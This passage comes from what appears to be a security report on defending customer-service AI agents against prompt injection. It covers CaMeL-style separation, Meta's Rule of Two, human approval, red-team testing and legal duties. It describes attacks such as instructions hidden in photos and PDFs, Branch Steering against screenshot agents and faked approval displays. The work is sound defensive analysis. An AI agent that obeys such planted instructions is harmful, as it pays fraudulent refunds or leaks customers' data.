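address  =  reader("find the accountant's address")  source: uploaded PDF
send the invoice for order to address                policy check here
```

A hidden instruction in the PDF can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the PDF. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. If separation were the only defense, the program would then send the invoice to the attacker.

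CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy function checks these labels before each tool call. A shop's policy might forbid sending customer data to an address taken from an upload until the customer has confirmed the address. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content can't change the sequence of actions and that no tool call breaks the stated policies, but a harmful call can still go through if the policies allow it.

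Researchers usually measure the cost on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL and 84% for the same test without a defence. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67% for CaMeL, probably from an earlier version of the results. FORGE's results on the same tasks, with GPT-4o, show how much the choice of rules matters:

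| Rules enforced by FORGE | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Each action must match the user's request and have an acceptable target | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| No important action once the model has read untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

In all three rows, the software also repeated the user's request after each set of tool results. The strictest rule was barely more secure than the middle one, but it nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

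CaMeL has a larger problem in customer service, because it trusts the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, make the same assumption for their own system and leave injections typed by the user out of scope. This assumption suits an assistant that reads its owner's email, but in the kettle shop the user may be the attacker. He can ask the privileged model for a harmful plan, and only the policy checks could then stop him. The shop can reduce this problem by writing the refund plan itself, so that the customer's message can only start it.

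CaMeL may also be slow. Based on GPT-4's response times, Tallam and Miller estimate that a request could take more than ten seconds if the quarantined model has to read ten messages. Newer models may be faster, and ordinary code can read structured files without a model. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to the person who reads it.

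### Successors in 2026

Later systems are meant to recover some of the lost usefulness. CaMeLoT (Nikolaou et al.) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. A rule can require, for example, that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed or passed to a person. If the plan breaks the rule, the model receives a description of the failure and can repair the plan.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built an agent called Prudentia that takes the security rules into account when it plans. It avoids reading untrusted text when the task doesn't require it, because reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every important action.

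*Flowsh* (2026) applies similar tracking to agents that run commands on a computer and reports that no attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output.

The version closest to photo handling is for agents that work from screenshots. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it predicted would appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice. A quarantined vision model then identified what was on the screen, and software selected the matching branch. The best systems kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

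Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that this design doesn't stop, which they call Branch Steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that the vision model misidentifies it and the agent clicks on it. Every step belongs to the approved plan, but the agent follows the wrong branch because of the fake notice. They tested two defences, comparing the picture of the page with its code and checking it with another vision model, and showed how attackers could get round both.

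The published measurements for CaMeL and these successors come from benchmarks, not from live customer service. The controls operators can already buy are simpler, such as Amazon's rules on tool calls and Fin's workflows with date and amount checks.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker way to assess a design. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

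- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. Meta requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also covers changes such as refunds and cancelled orders.

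Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads untrusted web content and has access to the user's private details. To limit its ability to change things or communicate externally, the assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment and opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones the model has composed. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. For instance, it can lose its ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems.

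The kettle agent reads customers' photos, can access their orders and issues refunds, so it has all three properties. Removing its refund tool would satisfy the rule, but staff would then have to issue every refund. Checks in code can validate refunds with less staff time, provided they test what matters.

Meta published the rule in October 2025, several months before it announced the support assistant involved in the Instagram takeovers. That assistant appears to have had all three properties. Comparing the email addresses, a step that was missing, would have been the kind of validation the rule calls for.

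Meta says the rule reduces the severity of prompt injection but doesn't prevent lesser harm, such as false information in a reply. It doesn't report measuring how the rule affects task completion. The rule also doesn't account for the amount of money at stake, so an agent that can refund 40 euros and one that can transfer a customer's savings fall into the same class.

### The kettle refund, rebuilt

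The kettle shop can combine these controls without a general-purpose planner, because a refund always follows roughly the same steps:

```
1  Login            confirms customer 58213
2  Order lookup     returns this customer's orders only
3  Photo reader     gets the photo and one fixed question, has no tools,
                    and must answer: cracked / intact / unclear
4  Refund rules     check the date, earlier refunds and account history
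5  Evidence check   asks for a return or live video if the rules require it
6  Payment system   pays the order price to the original card, once
7  Reply writer     gets the outcome, but not the photo or its text
```

The software accepts only the three permitted answers from the photo reader. If the answer is "unclear", it sends the case to a human representative. The model that talks to the customer can start the process, but it can't supply the photo reader's answer or change the amount.

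Suppose a customer photographs an intact kettle beside a note with instructions to refund 400 euros and email him the customer list. The photo reader may follow the note, but it cannot output either instruction. The worst it can do is wrongly answer "cracked". If the other checks pass, the customer then gets 40 euros back on his own card. The note never reaches the payment system or the model that writes the reply.

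A second customer sends a photo of his intact kettle with a generated crack added. The photo reader returns "cracked", which accurately describes the picture.

| Stage | Note hidden in the photo | Generated crack |
|---|---|---|
| Photo reader | May give a false answer | Describes the picture correctly |
| Refund rules | Block the 400 euros and the data request | Have nothing to block |
| Most the customer can get | 40 euros | 40 euros |
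| What would expose the fraud | Another look at the photo, or at the kettle | Evidence from outside the photo |

With this design, the hidden instruction can do only as much harm as a fabricated photo. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about a system that looks for invoices. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by sending an actual invoice. Step 5 is therefore necessary for both customers. It could let a first claim through and require a return for any further claim from the same account within a year.

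A phone version could use the same steps, with a model that turns the caller's description into one of a few fixed answers. An attacker who used altered audio to take control of this model could choose the answer, but could not transfer money to another account.

Honest customers lose some flexibility. A customer whose kettle smells of burning has no suitable answer in the list and must wait for a representative. The photo reader also can't use a customer's explanation that a crack is visible only from below, because it never receives the customer's message. The shop could add more questions and answers as such cases come up, but each addition would need its own rule.

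### Human approval

A person can judge things that the rules don't cover, such as an unusual fault or a customer's contradictory accounts of an accident. Who should approve an action depends on who the attacker might be. Asking the customer to confirm an action protects her from a planted review meant to make the agent cancel her order. It offers no protection when the customer is the attacker, so refunds need approval from the operator's staff.

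Human approval is a weak safeguard if an attacker can keep submitting requests. A reviewer who misses one bad request in ten has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten such requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the errors are independent. The risk is higher when reviewers are tired. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated reviewers who at first caught 90% of bad requests and became less accurate as requests piled up. When human approval was the only safeguard and the attacker fully controlled the model, a seriously harmful action got through in every simulated episode. Automatically refusing everything after the first approval request cut this to 17% of episodes, and refusing everything after the second cut it to 37%. When requests had to pass strict code checks before reaching the reviewer, no seriously harmful action got through. The reviewers' behaviour was assumed, so the simulation illustrates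 how the problem grows but does not measure how often real staff would fail.

Kolluri and colleagues describe confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests start to approve them without thinking. Prudentia reduces the number of requests by asking the user to approve a piece of content instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one approval can replace ten. But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the same approval lets the agent act on that too.

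Reviewers also need to see the real action. The Intigriti researchers showed that an attacker can make a support console display a fake earlier approval. OpenAI advises operators to show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service tells the reviewer too little. *Flowsh* similarly warns the reviewer about data that an action might leak. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where each piece of information came from, using labels that an attacker can't change. For the kettle, ordinary code could produce this request:

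```
Pay             40.00 euros to the card used for order 7731
Delivered       12 days ago                  shop records
Other claims    2 in the past 90 days        shop records
Damage          "cracked"                    customer's photo, not verified
```

The text contains nothing that the model or the customer wrote freely, so neither can add a reassuring sentence. It also draws the representative's attention to the two other claims. She could open the photo, but a good fake may well deceive her too, so she will learn more by asking the customer to return the kettle.

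## Security guidance, testing and legal duties

Most current security guidance for AI agents is based on the assumption that someone will eventually deceive the model, and it focuses on how operators can limit the damage. The main bodies that issue this guidance disagree more about which tasks a company should give an agent at all, and they cover images and sound much less than text.

### What the main bodies recommend

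In August 2026, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, updated its list of the ten main risks in language model applications. Prompt injection comes first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should.

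Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that a vote among practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents determined the rest. Prompt injection ranks first mainly because of the vote, and would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent injection, so that few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely used injection or if victims rarely noticed it.

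OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names the first three risks as hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the list's principle of "least agency", which limits how much an agent may do on its own. For example, an agent might be allowed to refund any kettle but still have to ask a person about a customer's second claim.

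NIST's (2025) taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and by what the attacker controls. A customer who uploads a photo has access to the model's input, while a stranger who plants a product review controls a resource the model later reads. NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to deploy a system, but it advises designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people can produce malicious output.

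David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C considers that comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a reliable remedy, and developers may expect one for prompt injection too. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and warns buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

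David C also passes on a design rule that a model processing someone's content should have only that person's privileges. In the kettle shop, a customer can request a refund but can't approve one, so the model that reads his photo shouldn't be able to approve one either. Someone who reviews a product has no right to see another customer's orders, so a model shouldn't read the review and those orders together.

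The strictest advice is the joint guidance on agents that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued in May 2026 with partner agencies including the NCSC. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out a bank agent that moves money and probably a shop agent that reads order histories. OWASP instead tells developers how to restrict such agents. Many companies already use agents in ways the joint guidance advises against, so they depend heavily on those restrictions.

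### Images and sound

OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection warned about instructions hidden in images and called for more research on defences. The 2026 edition adds attacks through images and audio to its description. Invicti, which sells security testing, describes these attacks as mostly undefended against. David C writes only about text.

NIST reports that giving a model overlapping inputs, such as a photo and a written description, doesn't necessarily make it more robust, even though one might expect it to notice when they disagree. Training a model to resist attacks may also become too expensive as the number of input combinations grows. NIST thinks defences built for one kind of input at a time are unlikely to work, because researchers can attack several kinds at once.

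Schneider (2026), in *Multimodal prompt injection*, recommends separate checks for images, audio and video, along with the separation of models described in the previous section. NVIDIA argues that scanning pictures for text is becoming less useful because newer models can reason about images directly, so attackers no longer need to include text. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that a picture is harmless.

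Fabricated evidence fits poorly into lists of this kind, because it can succeed without any fault in the model or its permissions.

### Measures for each route

The table applies this guidance and the findings of earlier sections to a customer service system. "Experiment" means a controlled test, "incident" means a real case or a flaw in a live product, and "expert judgement" means advice that nobody has properly measured in this setting.

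| Attack route | Recommended measure | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in photos and PDFs | Let a model without tools read the file and choose from fixed answers | Expert judgement, supported by experiments on text | A false "cracked" |
| Computed changes to pixels | Recompress the picture, or vote over masked copies | Experiment on open models | Attacks prepared for the defence |
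| Fabricated photos and documents | Ask for a return or live video when a claim is doubtful | Expert judgement from merchants | Counterfeit returns, and honest customers who give up |
| Altered sound | Compare each tool call with a separate transcript | Expert judgement | Transcription errors |
| Account recovery | Send codes only to contacts already on file | Incident | Customers who read out a code to a fraudster |
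| Cloned voices | Don't accept a voice as proof of identity | Experiment | Weak replacement questions |
| Persuasion | Enforce dates, amounts and eligibility in code | Experiment | Lies that no record can disprove |
| Instructions in company data | Keep outsiders' text away from private data, and restrict where data can go | Experiment | Misleading answers |
| Planted facts | Answer questions about policy and payment from approved pages only | Expert judgement | Errors in the approved pages |
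| Code in replies | Encode every reply before display | Incident, and long practice on websites | A staff screen that somebody forgot |
| False promises | Take prices and policy text from the operator's own systems | Incident | Other statements that customers reasonably believe |
| Forbidden or misleading content | Check the finished reply, and have a person approve advertisements | Experiment for filters, expert judgement for review | Harm that appears only in combination, and tired reviewers |

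An incident proves that a weakness is real but seldom shows how well the fix works. For instance, the Instagram takeovers exposed a missing email address check, but nobody has published how many attacks get past the repaired version. Operators therefore have to test their own systems, especially where the table gives only expert judgement.

### Testing one deployment

A developer's published test results describe a model, while a customer attacks a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and data. The testers' first job is to list everything that reaches the model and everything it can set in motion:

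```
Inputs     typed chat, photos, PDFs, phone calls, voice notes, emails,
           reviews, delivery notes, help pages, results of tool calls

Actions    show an order, pay a refund, change an address, send an email,
           store a note, hand over to staff, write a reply
```

For every input, testers ask who can write to it and which actions it could influence. NVISO's *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (2026) warns that most teams watch only what users type and what the model answers. Planted instructions arrive between those two points, in retrieved documents and tool results, so a team can pass all its tests without checking for them. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* suggests testing planted instructions early and leaving chat jailbreaks until last, because jailbreaks look impressive in screenshots but are the least valuable findings.

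The testers should adapt their attacks to the defences, so they need to know how the filters work, see the agent's replies and have enough time to revise their attempts. They should combine channels, for example by sending a harmless message with an altered photo. They should also spread attacks over time. A tester might leave a delivery note on Monday and have a colleague ask about the order on Thursday.

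A separate test should check what happens after the model fails. The testers can replace the model with a short program that makes the worst tool calls they can think of, such as refunding a stranger's order or emailing customer records to an unknown address. If the surrounding software blocks all these calls, its limits work regardless of how someone deceives the model. This test needs no clever prompts and gives the same result each time, so the shop can run it after every software change.

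Testers should judge an attack's success by what the agent did, because it can refuse a request in its reply after already making the payment. They can use a copy of the system with invented customers, a test payment account and a test mailbox. If each invented customer has a unique phone number, testers can search for it to check whether that customer's details have leaked.

The same test should measure how the system treats honest customers, because otherwise a filter that rejects half of all photos can look like an improvement. For each attack, the team should write a similar legitimate case, such as a real crack photographed in bad light, a caller with a strong accent on a poor line, or a customer who has lost her phone. The report should then state how many of these customers got what they were entitled to, how many had to supply extra proof, and how many had to wait for a representative.

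Repeating an attack test matters because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, a single trial misses it 90% of the time and ten independent trials miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Even 300 independent attempts without a success don't rule out a 1% success rate, which would produce that result 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

Results need a separate line for each channel. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts against the kettle shop:

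| Channel | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Photos | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Phone calls | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Delivery notes | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| All channels | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The average of 3.8% is misleading because it applies only to an attacker who picks channels in the same proportions as the tests. A real attacker can try each channel and then keep using delivery notes. The shop could also lower the average without fixing anything, by testing typed chat another 1,000 times. The average for a single channel can mislead in the same way if one type of photo or one tool accounts for most of the failures.

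Some attack routes will remain untested for lack of time or access. A tester who can only chat with an agent, for instance, can't examine where its training data came from. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), by Respan, a company that sells such tests, advises operators to label these routes as untested and not count them as passed.

NIST notes that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck could do. The shop should therefore retest after it changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the software that processes photos. After a small change of wording, rerunning past attacks and the honest requests may be enough. A new model or a new ability to take actions calls for new adaptive testing. Operators that rent a model should fix its version where the supplier allows this, because otherwise the model may change without being retested.

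### After launch

Staff investigating a suspicious refund need both the original photo and the version the model received, because resizing and recompression can reveal or erase an attack. For calls, they need the audio as well as the transcript. The log should also record retrieved passages, the model and instruction versions, every proposed tool call and the reason the software allowed or blocked it.

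David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. For example, ten blocked refunds from one account in an hour deserve attention even though the shop has lost nothing. Operators can also set alarms for events that should never occur. Attackers took over Instagram accounts for six weeks, but an alarm for any reset link sent to an address not on file could have alerted Meta on the first day.

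Spending alarms should cover both refunds and computing costs. If the shop normally pays 30 automatic refunds a day, an alarm at 15 in an hour gives staff time to react before the daily ceiling stops payments to everyone. That alarm won't catch a group that makes two false claims a day, so someone also has to review the monthly pattern of claims. For computing costs, Invicti reports that OWASP now considers a limit on the number of requests insufficient, because one crafted request can cost far more than another. OWASP also calls for spending caps and automatic cut-offs.

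When an alarm goes off, staff should be able to disable one tool without shutting down the whole service. With the refund tool off, the agent can still track parcels and queue refund requests for representatives. The switch has to work in the software that executes tool calls, because an attacker could persuade the model to ignore an instruction not to use the tool. A similar switch for each input channel would let the shop stop accepting PDFs while it investigates a malicious invoice. Staff should practise using both kinds of switch.

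Bug bounties can find flaws that the operator's own testers miss, as the Intigriti researchers' work on support agents showed. HackerDNA notes that many programmes exclude the model's behaviour, or accept prompt injection only if the researcher proves an effect on a connected system. Requiring such proof keeps out large numbers of screenshots of rude answers, but it could also exclude a false refund promise, which can cost the operator money without any tool call. The operator should provide test accounts, cap the computing costs a researcher may cause, and require anyone who reaches real customer data to stop immediately.

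After an attack, the operator has to work out which customers it affected, tell them what happened and repair the damage. Victims may need their account back, a cancelled order restored or a false complaint removed from their record. They also need a way to reach a human representative, as does an honest customer whose photo a detector wrongly flagged. The shop should tell her why it refused her claim, have someone who can overturn the decision review it, and delete the fraud flag.

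An agent must also not present the shop's policy as the limit of a customer's rights. In the EU, a seller is generally liable for at least two years for defects that existed at delivery. A customer whose kettle fails after seven weeks may therefore be entitled to a repair or replacement, even if the shop's refund period is 30 days.

### The privacy cost of recordings

Keeping good logs gives attackers a new target. Customers' photos can show their homes, children or identity cards, and a stolen archive of support calls could help criminals clone the voices of thousands of people. Respan reports that OWASP counts logs among the places where sensitive data can leak.

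The shop can reduce this risk by keeping originals for a short time, perhaps 30 days, and longer only for flagged or disputed cases. Few employees should have access to them. For other cases it can keep the tool calls and the decision, which contain much less personal information. However, the shop may then be unable to investigate an attack discovered months later, such as one that began with an old delivery note. Staff should also not let an AI assistant with powerful tools summarise the logs, since an instruction planted in them can manipulate that assistant just as well.

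### What the law requires

Guidance from OWASP, NIST and the NCSC doesn't bind private companies by itself, though Respan notes that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline. Binding duties come from several laws, most of which don't mention prompt injection.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, protection against poisoned data and inputs designed to make a model err. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed an amendment that postpones it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

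Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not apply to most retail customer service agents, because answering questions and issuing refunds aren't high-risk uses under the Act. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness and setting prices for life or health insurance. A voice agent that infers callers' emotions from their speech may also be high-risk. Software that only confirms a caller's identity by voice does not count as a high-risk biometric system, even though cloned voices can defeat it.

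Article 50, on transparency, applies much more widely and has been in force since 2 August 2026. Providers must design a service agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it. The May agreement gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking rule. A company that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic generated images of existing objects, so an advertisement with a generated picture of a real kettle might need a label. These rules help honest people judge what they see, but they won't prevent deliberate fraud.

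The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and including regular testing. An operator would find it hard to defend giving an agent access to every customer's record without checking who was asking. If an attack exposes personal data, the operator must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A supplier that processes the data on the operator's behalf must report a breach to the operator without undue delay. A refund obtained with a fake photo usually triggers none of these notices, because no personal data has leaked.

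The GDPR also allows a company to keep personal data in its logs only as long as the purpose of the data requires, so a possible future security need doesn't justify storing every call indefinitely.

In the United States, duties depend on the state and the industry. At the federal level, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers lenders and other financial companies outside banking, including retailers that issue their own credit cards. These companies must restrict access to customer information. Those that don't monitor their systems continuously must also arrange a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months, unless they have information on fewer than 5,000 consumers. If someone obtains the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation, the company must notify the commission within 30 days of discovering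 it. A kettle shop that issues its own credit card would therefore have to protect the records its service agent can read, but the rule generally wouldn't cover a shop that only accepts other companies' cards.
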